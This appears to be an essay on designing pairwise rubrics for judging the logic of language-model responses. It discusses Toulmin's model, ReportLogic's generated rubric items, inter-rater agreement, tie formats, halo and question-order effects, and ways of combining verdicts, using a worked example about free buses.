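For all the texts combined, alpha was 0.48. The figures for articles and blog posts are rough because they come from only 16 texts, but the drop is large. The articles and blog posts averaged about 700 words and took 14 minutes each to annotate, compared with four minutes for a comment or forum post. ReportLogic's English reports are at least four times as long.

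The annotators did not mark warrants, so the study cannot show how well people distinguish warrants from grounds. The nearest evidence is that when one annotator marked a passage as a premise, another called it backing 16% of the time and left it unmarked 23% of the time.

In *A School Student Essay Corpus* (2024), three annotators marked the components of arguments in 120 essays, using categories other than Toulmin's. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.81 on the components but 0.58 on whether one component supported another, attacked it or had no relation to it. A warrant is a relation of this kind, so reviewers will probably agree more easily on what the evidence is than on whether it supports the claim.

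In Toulmin's account, grounds answer the question "What have you got to go on?" and warrants answer "How do you get there?" A reviewer can ask both questions about the main conclusion of each response without having to label every sentence. If one sentence answers both, as B's sentence about walkers arguably does, the reviewer can count it under both dimensions and should treat the other response the same way.

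ReportLogic's reviewers, who only compared responses, reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 for evidence and 0.73 for warrants. Items written for the particular pair raised agreement above that reached with general definitions on every dimension except warrants. An item can identify which causal step to examine, but reviewers still have to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

### Gaps that reviewers fill

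The report says that a growing industry drives demand for lysis devices but never mentions the bottleneck that connects the two. A reviewer who knows how laboratories work may think of the bottleneck and not notice that it is missing from the report. OpenAI's o3 may have filled gaps between sentences in the same way when Zhao and colleagues tested it as a judge, and it also missed weakened warrants relatively often.

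*TRACE* records how it reconstructed an argument and measures how far the reconstruction departs from the original wording, a distance it calls the "charity delta". A reviewer can do much the same by writing down every sentence they had to add to make an argument work. Charitable reading is a good way to find out what a response means, but the response should not get credit for sentences the reviewer added.

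Reviewers may also be more charitable when they like the conclusion. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had people rate the logic of advice on personal dilemmas. The instructions told raters to consider, before scoring, whether they would give the same score if the reasoning supported a different stance. For the bus query, a reviewer who favors free buses could apply this check by imagining an equally large gap in an argument against them.

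### Hedges and real qualifiers

A response can also seem careful without limiting its claims. Phrases like "results may vary" and "further research is needed" would fit almost any report, but a reviewer working through a long one may count them as qualifiers.

One of Zhao and colleagues' deliberately damaged reports shows the effect of removing qualifiers. In the original, distributed ledgers, the shared databases behind cryptocurrencies, could make financial markets more transparent, but problems with scalability, regulation and energy use remain. In the damaged version, the change is "inevitable" and will need only minor adjustments.

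The original is clearly better, but it lists problems without specifying what would make the forecast fail. Adding "Unless regulators refuse to recognize ownership records kept on a ledger" would give the reader something to watch for.

A reviewer can test a hedge longer than one word by imagining it in a response on another subject. If it fits there equally well, it probably adds nothing to the claim. A single word such as "probably" would fit anywhere, so it deserves credit if the response gives a reason for the doubt. In Toulmin's argument about Harry, "presumably" is justified because the rebuttal gives the conditions under which the claim would be wrong.

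### One score or separate parts

In a recent rubric, Poole and Jahanbakhsh based a criterion on Toulmin's model to judge whether a language model's advice remained logical when they adapted it to each user's values. The recommendation is the claim, and the reasoning provides the grounds, warrant and backing. A good response must also address the main trade-off, which corresponds to the rebuttal, and respect the user's constraints, which correspond to the qualifier.

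The raters gave each response a single score from 1 to 5 for how well the reason supported the answer. A low score could therefore mean that the response had invented facts, ignored a constraint or contradicted itself.

Fifty-two people gave 549 ratings, and the kappa between two human raters was only 0.10. It was 0.21 between a human and GPT-4o, which used the same instructions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh treat the higher figure as support for the automated judge, but 0.21 is also low. Agreement may be low partly because most of the advice was adequate. Average human ratings for the three methods they tested ranged only from 3.88 to 4.10, which leaves little variation for raters to agree on.

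Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, keep the parts separate. Their rubric is for explanations of a choice, such as why answer D is correct in a multiple-choice test. It sorts them into three types, each of which contains everything in the type before it:

| Type | Required parts | Requirements for a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | A choice and a reason | Correct grammar, suitable words, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness, coherence |
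| Justification | Evidence as well | Plausible evidence |
| Argument | Emotional appeals and qualifiers as well | A clear stance |

The reviewer first checks whether a part is present and then whether it is good. This order also makes sense for comparing logic, because "no evidence" and "weak evidence" are different faults. By these definitions, the cell-lysis passage would count as commentary at most, since it gives reasons for the market's growth but no evidence.

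In other respects, the rubric is less suitable for judging logic. It has no separate component for a warrant. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues define an argument by its intent to persuade and draw on rhetoric rather than Toulmin, so their "qualifiers" are markers of the writer's attitude, including words that strengthen a claim. The evaluation also stops at the first failure, so a long-winded explanation with excellent evidence is a "bad commentary" and gets no credit for its evidence. Lack of conciseness was the main fault in explanations by language models.

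Two human evaluators applied the rubric to 920 explanations. Their agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on the individual parts and qualities. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed this agreement measure for nested labels, so the scores are not comparable with kappa. Most of the explanations were justifications, which probably made agreement easier.

### The arguments in the two bus responses

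Both bus responses cite the rise in ridership in other cities that stopped charging fares, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

B's evidence is slightly better. Neither response names a city or gives a source. A covers more topics, including low-income residents and cost figures, but its only evidence on traffic is about ridership. B adds who the new riders were, which a councillor would need to know to predict the effect on traffic. A reviewer who gave more weight to A's range could reasonably call it a tie.

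B also wins on warrants. It explains that people who used to walk do not take cars off the road when they board a bus, while A omits the corresponding step. A should lose for that omission rather than because B contradicts it, since A's argument would have a gap even if B's statement about the riders were false.

A's point about fairness is more complete, since any councillor can supply the premise that helping people on low incomes is good. But A does not explain why the city should make the buses free for everyone instead of only for people on low incomes.

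B also has a gap near the end. If drivers respond mainly to the price of parking, the city could raise parking charges and keep its bus fares, and B never explains what free buses would add. This makes B's recommendation weaker than it looks, though B still explains more of its reasoning about traffic than A does.

B is clearly better on qualifiers and counterpoints. A claims without qualification that free buses would reduce traffic "here too", and its two-year timetable changes the plan without making that claim more cautious. B's "usually" only describes how people discuss the question, but its "unless" introduces a condition that would change the recommendation. B also acknowledges the obvious argument for free buses, that ridership would probably grow, and explains why that would not be enough. It does not mention low-income residents, so the councillor would still have to answer that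 objection without help from B.

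## Turning a dimension into a question reviewers can answer

A reviewer who understands warrants knows to check whether a response explains why its evidence supports its conclusion. But response A has several conclusions: free buses would reduce traffic, they would help low-income residents, and the city should phase in the change over two years. If one reviewer checks the argument about traffic and another checks the argument about low-income residents, they can reach opposite verdicts even though both understand the definition. A rubric item therefore has to specify which argument to compare. Its author can write one question for all pairs of responses or a new question for each pair.

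### Fixed and instance-specific rubrics

If reviewers answer the same question about every pair, a developer can compare this year's verdicts with last year's, and other researchers can reuse the rubric. The rubric's author can also try the question on a few dozen pairs and correct any wording that reviewers misread before the main study begins, which isn't possible with a question written for a single pair.

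A fixed question has to suit every query, though, so it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Two case studies might be ample for advice on a career change but far too few for a claim about a drug. Zhao and colleagues chose instance-specific items because the amount of evidence a report needs, and the steps it has to spell out, depend on the research question.

The drawback is that reviewers no longer answer the same question for every pair. Suppose the bus query has a third response, C. The evidence item is about traffic when comparing A and B, costs when comparing B and C, and low-income residents when comparing C and A. B could beat A, C could beat B, and A could beat C, even if every reviewer judged perfectly. A ranking method that gives each model a single strength cannot represent this cycle.

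The number of instance-specific items also grows quickly. To rank 16 language models, Zhao and colleagues compared every pair of models on each of 262 test queries. That made 120 pairs per query and about 250,000 items in total, far more than people could check.

An author can also write one set of items for a query and use it for every response. *CriticGen* (2026), which generates feedback on language models' answers, compares this approach with writing a rubric for each answer. In a test on 180 questions with three to five answers each, the answer-specific rubrics changed from answer to answer, which question-only rubrics cannot do. *CriticGen* treats this as an advantage because feedback should address the faults an answer has. When reviewers compare two responses, however, using answer-specific items makes the verdict depend partly on what the items' author noticed.

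### How ReportLogic produces its items

ReportLogic's items come from a language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and pass through the reviewers' hands before use:

1. Claude receives the query, both reports, and the definitions of the eight dimensions. Each definition comes with a note on what the question should compare.
2. For each dimension, Claude writes a comparison question, a good example, a bad example, and a hint about where to look in the reports.
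3. Each reviewer checks that the question addresses the intended dimension, that the examples fit the question, and that the hint leads to passages a person can inspect.
4. If an item fails this check, the reviewer flags it and the generator writes a new one.

Zhao and colleagues read sample items from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and chose Claude as the generator because they found its items clearer and closer to the dimensions. Every item in the full dataset had the required format, which shows that Claude followed instructions, but a question in the right format can still be unfair to one of the reports.

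Claude also had six drafting rules:

- Write the item for this query and these two reports, without using a template.
- Make the question understandable on its own and phrase it as a comparison.
- Name the actual claim or topic, because "the key claim" could refer to several.
- Name the logical quality under comparison, and avoid words like "clearer" or "more reasonable" without a criterion.
- Make both examples illustrate the same point as the question.
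- Tie the hint to something visible in the text, such as a statement of evidence, a linking sentence or a qualifier.

The rules about naming the claim and the quality do most to prevent the misunderstanding over response A. The rule about visible features is riskier, because reviewers can find a study or a "because" in a response even when it supports nothing. A hint should therefore direct them to a passage and let them judge it.

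A rubric author who wants agreement will be tempted to ask about the features themselves. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two language models judge research reports against 931 yes-or-no criteria. The models disagreed on 27.9% of judgments about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about depth or listing things.

### A weak and a strong item

Here are two invented items on warrants for the bus responses:

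| | Weak item | Strong item |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which response has the clearer and more reasonable argument? | Which response better explains whether higher bus ridership would reduce traffic? |
| Good example | Gives a full and convincing explanation. | States how the new riders used to travel and what this means for the number of cars. |
| Bad example | Names no sources. | Goes straight from higher ridership to less traffic. |
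| Where to look | Words such as "therefore" and "consequently" | The sentences that connect ridership with traffic |

The weak question could apply to any argument in either response. Its good example contains praise for an explanation but no description of one, and its bad example is about evidence rather than warrants. The hint would mislead reviewers, because response A contains both words and response B contains neither. A reviewer who followed it would credit A for signaling an inference that A never explains.

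The strong item follows all six rules. Reviewers now check both responses for the same step, and B wins because A leaves it out.

### How much the items raised agreement

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of the items on 200 pairs of reports, drawn at random from their test set. Three trained reviewers judged the pairs under three conditions: with no rubric, with fixed definitions of the eight dimensions, and with instance-specific items. This table shows how far they agreed on the overall verdict:

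| Condition | Fleiss' kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.37 | 70.11% |
| Fixed definitions | 0.67 | 78.73% |
| Instance-specific items | 0.71 | 81.70% |

Fixed definitions account for most of the improvement, raising raw agreement by 8.6 percentage points. Kappa rose even more steeply because chance agreement also fell. The instance-specific items added another 3.0 points to raw agreement, but that gain could be due to chance, since each percentage has a standard error of roughly two points with 200 pairs.

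The wording of the rubric may not explain all of the larger gain either. Reviewers with a rubric gave a verdict on each dimension as well as an overall one, while those without one gave only an overall verdict. Having to give eight separate verdicts makes people read more carefully, and that alone might make them agree more. The reviewers also seem to have judged the same pairs under every condition, in which case they may have agreed more in later rounds because they knew the reports better.

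Agreement on the separate dimensions was as follows:

| Dimension | Kappa with fixed definitions | Kappa with instance-specific items | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Global coherence | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Internal consistency | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Concept introduction | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Local coherence | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Evidence | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
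| Warrants | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Qualifiers and counterpoints | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.07 |

Seven small gains and no losses make it more likely that the instance-specific items had some effect. But the same people judged the same reports, so the gains are not independent evidence.

Internal consistency has by far the lowest kappa in both columns. An item can direct reviewers to a contradiction only if the generator has found it, and otherwise it can hardly be more specific than the definition. Claude's instructions are also least helpful here. Under them, a question about evidence should compare how concrete and relevant the evidence is, but a question about consistency should ask which report is "more internally consistent and logically self-contained", which only restates the quality.

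Reviewers can also find the same figures and disagree about whether they conflict. In the report on China's social strata, the shares contradict each other only if the strata do not overlap, and the report doesn't make clear whether they do. One reviewer may call this a contradiction, while another calls it an unclear definition and judges the report consistent.

The low kappa may be partly a statistical artifact. If reviewers found no contradiction in most reports, most of their verdicts would be ties, and kappa can be low when one verdict dominates, even if reviewers usually agree. Zhao and colleagues don't report raw agreement for each dimension, so we can't tell how much this effect contributed.

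### Whether models choose the right criteria

Reviewers can agree on the answer to an irrelevant question. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with criteria written by experts and by a language model. It used 1,147 pairs of responses to requests ranging from general chat to programming, and favored difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each request, experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria without seeing any response.

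In the human part of the study, two people experienced in evaluating language models compared 100 randomly chosen pairs. They picked the response that the original data recorded as better in 92.0% of cases with the experts' criteria and 61.0% with criteria written by Google's Gemini. Random choice would give about 50%. Gemini itself picked the recorded better response in 83.0% of cases with the experts' criteria and 54.0% with its own.

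A plausible criterion can reverse a verdict, as one of the requests shows. Someone asks what savings of 120,000 will amount to in 30 years, but gives no interest rate. Under the experts' criteria, a response that asks for the missing rate is better. The model's criteria are about the arithmetic, so under them a response that assumes a rate of 3% and calculates correctly is better.

The study included no condition in which people judged without criteria, so it can't show whether Gemini's criteria misled the reviewers or just failed to help them with difficult pairs. It is also only indirect evidence about ReportLogic, whose generator reads both reports and works from eight definitions that people wrote, whereas Gemini had to produce criteria without being told what mattered. Zhang and colleagues also compared five automatic methods for writing criteria, and the one that recovered the largest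 share of the experts' criteria (53.8%) started from general criteria that people had chosen.

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which researchers changed responses to raise or lower their scores on one set of criteria and checked whether their scores on another set changed too. Criteria from the language model Qwen3.8-27B overlapped moderately with experts' criteria, and the two sets gave correlated scores. But changing responses to satisfy the model's criteria did not improve their scores on the experts' criteria at all, although making responses worse by one set usually lowered their scores on the other. A model's criteria may therefore be good enough to recognize a damaged response but still be a poor guide to which of two competent responses is better.

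### The risk of steering

A generator that has read both responses can write a question with only one possible answer. The strong bus item comes close to this. Its good example nearly paraphrases response B and its bad example nearly paraphrases response A, so three reviewers could agree perfectly by matching the examples to the responses, without judging any reasoning.

In that case they would at least be right about the traffic argument. But the generator could have written this question instead:

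> Which response better explains how free buses would affect residents on low incomes?

This item also names a claim and a logical quality. Only A discusses these residents, so every reviewer would choose A. Both questions are about warrants and would produce unanimous verdicts, but for opposite responses, because the claim named in each question already determines the winner.

Zhao and colleagues can reply that reviewers check the items. This check helps catch an item like the weak one in the table, whose bad example belongs to another dimension. It would not catch the question about low incomes, because that question fits its dimension and a reviewer can easily find the relevant passage. To object, the reviewer would have to notice, before comparing the reports, that the item leaves out the more important argument.

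People also tend to accept a model's suggestions when their job is to review them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label the themes in quotes from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. Five people annotated each quote. Without suggestions, a majority of the five applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority applied 81–87% of them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five applied rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

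The workers were still paying attention, since they failed control questions about as often with suggestions as without. They also felt more confident in their labels when they had suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues warn that agreement will inevitably rise when several annotators see the same suggestions, which makes it a poor sign of reliability. A rubric item influences reviewers less than a suggested label does, because it leaves the verdict to them, and ReportLogic's reviewers are specialists. But all three reviewers see the same item, so their agreement may still overstate reliability.

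In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) examine whether agreement can rise without better judgement. They had five language models score texts with a rubric and found the clauses on which the models disagreed most. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote only those clauses, without seeing any human scores. For a collection of news summaries, the models' agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Their agreement with experts did not detectably change (Kendall's tau moved by −0.007, with a margin of error from −0.037 to 0.021).

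As a control, Han and Kim had the same model rewrite an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest. Agreement among the judges barely changed, at 0.572, so the effect came from resolving the ambiguity in the disputed clauses. Their explanation is that an ambiguous clause has several readings, and a model that rewrites it commits all the judges to one, which may not be the one the experts had in mind. They suggest using disagreement to find the ambiguous clauses, and human judgments or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

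On two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of casual chat, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. Their judges were language models, and three of the five, including the one that rewrote the clauses, were Claude models. Han and Kim show that a rubric can gain agreement without gaining accuracy, but not whether this happened with ReportLogic's human reviewers.

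ReportLogic's fixed definitions, which weren't tailored to any particular pair, had already brought kappa to 0.67, so steering could explain at most the remaining 0.04 of the rise. But kappa measures only how much reviewers agree, and steering could also change which response they agree on. Counting how often the majority verdict on a pair changed when the items replaced the definitions would help check for this. If two-to-one splits mostly became unanimous for the same report, the items probably made the question clearer. If many majorities switched to the other report, someone would have to find out which verdict was right.

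The results from automated judges in ReportLogic cannot settle this. These judges too matched the human verdicts most often with instance-specific items, less often with fixed definitions and least often with no rubric. However, the reviewers who gave those verdicts had used instance-specific items themselves. If an item led the reviewers to prefer one report, it would probably lead a language model to prefer the same one, and their agreement would count as a success.

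### Items written from the query alone

The most direct protection is to write the items before anyone has seen the two responses. Zhang and colleagues imposed this rule on their experts to keep features of the responses out of the criteria. Their reviewers' 92.0% accuracy shows that such criteria can still be specific enough to separate difficult pairs, although many of the requests contained explicit requirements that are easier to check than an argument. For the bus query, an item on warrants might read:

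> Which response better explains why free buses would or would not have the effects it discusses? The effects its recommendation depends on should count most.
>
> **Good example, on another topic:** Library fines keep away people who cannot pay them, so abolishing fines would bring some of those people back.
>
> **Bad example, on another topic:** Abolishing library fines would increase the number of visitors.
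>
> **Where to look:** The sentences between the proposal and each effect.

The examples show the difference between an explanation and a bare claim without resembling either response. B should still win, because its recommendation depends on traffic and it explains more of that argument. But a reviewer could reasonably give A more credit for its point about fairness, so agreement might be lower than with the strong item. The strong item would have hidden this disagreement about the responses.

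An author who hasn't read any responses may also not foresee what will matter. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine developers who used a tool to help them write criteria for checking a language model's output. As they graded outputs, they thought of new criteria and reinterpreted old ones, which the study calls criteria drift. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said about a criterion. For another criterion, two participants had required every name that the model extracted from a text to be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this only of most names.

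Such a change can reflect a discovery about what matters, or it can lower the standard to fit what the model produces. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt. When its participants wrote criteria while reviewing outputs, some themes from their earlier criteria became less common, possibly because the outputs had narrowed their attention.

As a compromise, the author could read other responses to the same query, but not the two under comparison. The author would then see that answers about free buses often disagree over who the new riders are, without learning which answer the item will favor. It is unclear how much this would help a language model. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write criteria from a task description alone, and again after seeing a good and a bad output. The share of Llama's criteria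 that matched human ones rose from 73% to 94%, while GPT-4o's fell from 86% to 68%. Each share is based on fewer than 30 criteria.

An experiment could test for steering by repeating ReportLogic's study with different reviewers in each of four groups:

| Group | What its items are based on |
|---|---|
| 1 | The definitions of the dimensions only |
| 2 | The definitions and the query |
| 3 | The definitions, the query and both responses |
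| 4 | The same material as group 3, but with items that a different model wrote independently |

If reviewers within group 2 agreed as well as those within group 3, there would be little reason to show the generator the responses. If reviewers within group 3 agreed more, comparing them with group 4 would help explain why. If reviewers within groups 3 and 4 mostly agreed but the two groups often chose different winners, the verdicts would depend on who wrote the items, as with the questions about traffic and low incomes. Matching verdicts would not rule out steering altogether, because two generators could share a bias.

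The experiment would also need some pairs with a known answer. ReportLogic's deliberately damaged reports would work, since each is worse than its original on one dimension. A generator that sees both versions may notice the damage and point to it, so reviewers' success with its items would partly measure the generator's judgement. If group 2 found the damage more often than group 1, the reviewers would have found it themselves, helped only by a better question.

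## Ties, separate verdicts and the overall verdict

Besides writing items that make clear what to compare, a rubric's designer has to choose which answers reviewers may give, whether the overall question comes before or after the dimensions, and how to combine the verdicts of several reviewers. Any of these choices can change which response wins.

### Answer formats

The simplest format is a forced choice between A and B. In *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), listeners compared pairs of recordings of the same sentence, most of them synthetic, with a reference. They had to name an overall winner but could call a tie on five separate qualities, such as emotion and timing, and did so in 55.1% of those judgments. A forced choice would have turned each of those ties into a vote, with no way to tell guesses from preferences afterwards. Random guesses would cancel out over many pairs,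 but reviewers who see no difference in logic may pick the longer response, which would bias the results toward length.

Ties are especially common on narrow questions. In one of the speech study's test sets, most listeners called a tie for 25% of the pairs when judging emotion, but for 88% when judging audio faults such as clipping. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), about three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties.

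A tie vote doesn't record why the reviewer chose it. The reviewer may have found the responses equally good, been unable to decide, or wanted to finish. The query can also make a tie more likely. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined 3,000 votes from Arena, the public ranking site, and found ties about 1.4 times as likely on the easiest queries and on the most objective ones. For example, if someone asks when the last bus leaves, two very different models may give the same correct time.

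A "both are bad" button separates poor ties from other ties. A voter can choose the better response by comparing the two texts, but calling both bad also requires a standard, which can change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

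The extra votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed the same. The stronger model's share of the remaining votes for a winner showed no trend in 2024. Voters apparently became harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better. New voters cannot explain the whole rise, because it also appeared among repeat votes from the same network address.

This format therefore has two drawbacks. Someone who clicks "both are bad" may find one response less bad, but the vote does not record which. Votes from different months are also hard to compare, although Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift between months by estimating it from other unchanged pairs in the same month. A simpler safeguard is to ask separately which response is better and whether the better one is good enough.

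A graded scale records how large the difference is. Reviewers for *MAUVE* (2021), a study of machine-written text, could choose either text "definitely" or "slightly", or call a tie, though the instructions told them to do so sparingly. Such a scale would distinguish response B's clear lead on consistency from response A's slight lead on task alignment. But two reviewers who see the same difference may still answer differently, one with "slightly" and the other with "definitely".

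### Qualities that a response has or lacks

For some qualities, asking which response is better may be the wrong question. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to write dialogues, such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe. Language models then wrote their own versions of single turns. Annotators saw the writer's turn next to a model's, without knowing the source of either. They judged how similar the two were in content and style, and whether the model's turn was a reasonable continuation.

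In a pilot, Subasic and colleagues asked annotators which of two replies was more reasonable. Annotators struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another consistently, because they saw reasonableness as something a reply either has or lacks. The researchers concluded that forcing the comparison would add noise and reduce agreement, so the main study used a yes-or-no question.

All the language models scored nearly the same for reasonableness, though their scores for content and style differed. Most current models can write a reasonable next turn, so the question about reasonableness no longer distinguishes between them.

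Of ReportLogic's eight dimensions, internal consistency is the most similar to reasonableness. A reviewer who finds no contradiction in either report has little basis for calling one more consistent. An item could first ask whether each report contradicts itself, and ask for a comparison only if both do. Warrants can be compared even when both are adequate, because one explanation can still be more complete than the other.

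### The halo effect and the order of questions

Separate verdicts are useful only if reviewers judge each dimension separately. Failing to do so is called the halo effect. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* gives the example of an examiner who lets a medical student's communication influence the marks for other skills. Similarly, a reviewer impressed by response B's argument about parking might overlook that the response doesn't explain the term "farebox recovery".

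Halo is hard to detect from the verdicts alone. *SurveyLens* (2026), which evaluates machine-written surveys of research, measured how often an expert who preferred one system on one dimension also preferred it on another. A high figure could mean halo, or that one system was better on both dimensions. Agreement between raters doesn't rule out halo. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed with each other and still showed halo effects.

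Asking for the overall verdict last can somewhat limit its influence on the separate verdicts. The listeners in the speech study chose an overall winner first, although their instructions warned that a recording could win overall and still lose on a single quality. ReportLogic's reviewers judged the separate qualities first. They may still have formed a favorite while reading, but they didn't have to commit to it before judging those qualities.

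The order of survey questions can have a large effect on the answers. *Effect of Item Order on Certain Psychometric Properties* describes a study in which researchers asked people how happy they were in general and how happy they were with their dating life. The two answers correlated at 0.16 when the general question came first and at 0.55 when the dating question came first. Thinking about dating had apparently changed what people considered when they judged their lives as a whole.

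According to *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, answers to general questions often shift after specific ones, while answers to specific questions stay fairly stable. This complicates the case for ReportLogic's order, which puts the dimensions first. If the pattern held for comparing texts, that order would mainly change the overall verdict and do little to protect the separate ones. That would still help a rubric on logic, since the overall verdict is supposed to reflect the dimensions.

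But reviewers may also give too little weight to a fault they have already recorded. In ten preregistered experiments, reported in *How Does Rating Specific Features of an Experience Alter Consumers' Overall Evaluations*, Mehr and Simmons (2024) found that people rated a poor experience more favorably overall if they also had to rate specific parts of it, such as a restaurant's food, service and ambiance. In related work, *How Do Various Ways of Collecting Feedback Affect Consumers' Evaluations?*, they found that people who can rate a particularly bad feature directly are less likely to include it in their overall rating. A reviewer who has already marked response A down for giving two different costs might likewise feel that they have dealt with that fault. The overall question should therefore remind reviewers to count the faults they recorded earlier.

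Asking people to explain themselves before they rate can make their ratings less extreme. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?*, found that people who rated a service before writing a review gave higher ratings to good service and lower ratings to bad service than people who wrote first. They also compared about 7.7 million reviews from Yelp, where users rate first, and Letterboxd, where they write first. Ratings were more extreme on Yelp, but the order may not be the reason, because Yelp covers restaurants and other businesses while Letterboxd covers films.

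None of these experiments asked people to compare two texts, so they don't show which order is better for a comparison rubric. A designer could find out by giving a random half of reviewers the overall question first. Pairs in which one response has a single deliberate fault would be the most informative, because any penalty on the other dimensions would be halo.

A more thorough remedy is to judge the dimensions at different times. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, on university admissions, recommends scoring one part of every application before starting the next. For generated text, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports that judging each criterion in a separate task makes the verdicts less correlated but costs more. With ReportLogic's eight dimensions, reviewers would have to read two long reports eight times. A cheaper compromise is to use separate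 tasks only for the dimensions that reviewers are most likely to confuse.

### From separate verdicts to an overall verdict

There are several ways to combine the dimensions:

| Method | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's synthesis | The reviewer weighs everything and chooses | Nobody can see which weights the reviewer used |
| Count | The response that wins more dimensions wins | A slight lead counts as much as a serious fault |
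| Fixed weights | Each dimension won adds a set number of points | The designer has to justify the numbers |
| Priority order | The most important dimension decides, and later ones only break ties | A slight lead at the top outweighs everything below it |
| Estimated weights | A statistical model finds the weights that best predict people's choices | The weights reproduce people's habits, good or bad |

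ReportLogic lets the reviewer decide how to combine the eight verdicts into an overall one, so a reviewer can judge that one serious fault outweighs several slight leads. But two reviewers with the same eight verdicts can choose different winners, so it helps to ask each of them which dimension decided their overall verdict.

A count of the separate verdicts can be checked, but it depends on how the designer divided the qualities into dimensions. When dimensions overlap, as evidence and warrants do, one fault can lose a response two points. Splitting a dimension in two also doubles its influence, even if no one decided that it matters more.

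Adding up the separate verdicts can still predict the overall verdict well. Huo and colleagues scored each of five qualities by subtracting the votes for one recording from the votes for the other and dividing by the number of listeners. They then added the five scores with equal weight. The total predicted the majority's overall choice in 93.0% of 302 comparisons of Japanese speech. A more flexible model with separate weights did no better, at 92.1%. For Spanish speech, where listeners agreed less, the equal-weight total predicted the majority's choice in 82.6% of comparisons. These figures may be inflated, because the listeners had already chosen an overall winner and may have adjusted their other answers to match.

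Jahan and colleagues estimated weights for the nine qualities they tested as predictors of people's preferences between long answers. They fed each answer's scores into a logistic regression, a simple linear model for predicting one of two outcomes, which gave these weights:

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
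| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

To compare two answers, the model multiplies the difference in each score by its weight and adds the results. It turns the sum *s* into a probability of winning with the formula

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Assuming the scores entered the model on their five-point scales, an answer that leads by one point on coherence and is otherwise equal has *s* = 0.59 and a 64% chance of winning. If it also trails by one point on completeness, *s* falls to 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18 and its chance of winning falls to about 55%.

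This model picked the preferred answer 68.3% of the time on answers it had not seen. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, which read the answers directly, scored between 68.3% and 69.4%, and GPT-4o reached 69.8% when given definitions of the nine qualities. Differences this small could be due to chance. The transparent formula did about as well as language models that were strong at the time, but all of them got nearly a third of the preferences wrong.

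The negative weight for relevance shows why a designer should not copy estimated weights into a rubric. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers may score high on relevance without being preferred. The weight may also be negative because relevant answers tend to be complete and coherent too, and when scores overlap, a fitted model can give one of them a negative weight to correct for the others. Neither explanation justifies rewarding irrelevant answers, because estimated weights describe which scores predicted past choices, not what a rubric ought to count.

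### When majorities contradict each other

Combining the verdicts of several reviewers creates a further problem. Suppose three reviewers compare A and B on three dimensions, and each prefers the response that wins more of them:

| | Global coherence | Evidence | Warrants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | A | A | B | A |
| Reviewer 2 | A | B | A | A |
| Reviewer 3 | B | B | B | B |
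| Majority | A | B | B | A |

Two of the three reviewers prefer A overall, yet B wins two of the three dimensions by majority. No reviewer has made a mistake. Reviewers 1 and 2 each narrowly prefer A but disagree about where it is weak, while reviewer 3 prefers B on all three dimensions. Five of the nine separate verdicts are therefore for B. Voting theorists know this as a version of Ostrogorski's paradox, in which voters choose one party although the majority sides with the other on most issues.

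The same result can occur in ReportLogic, where a majority decides each dimension and, separately, the overall verdict. A designer who never asks the overall question and instead counts the majority verdicts on the dimensions would report B as the winner, although most of the reviewers would have chosen A.

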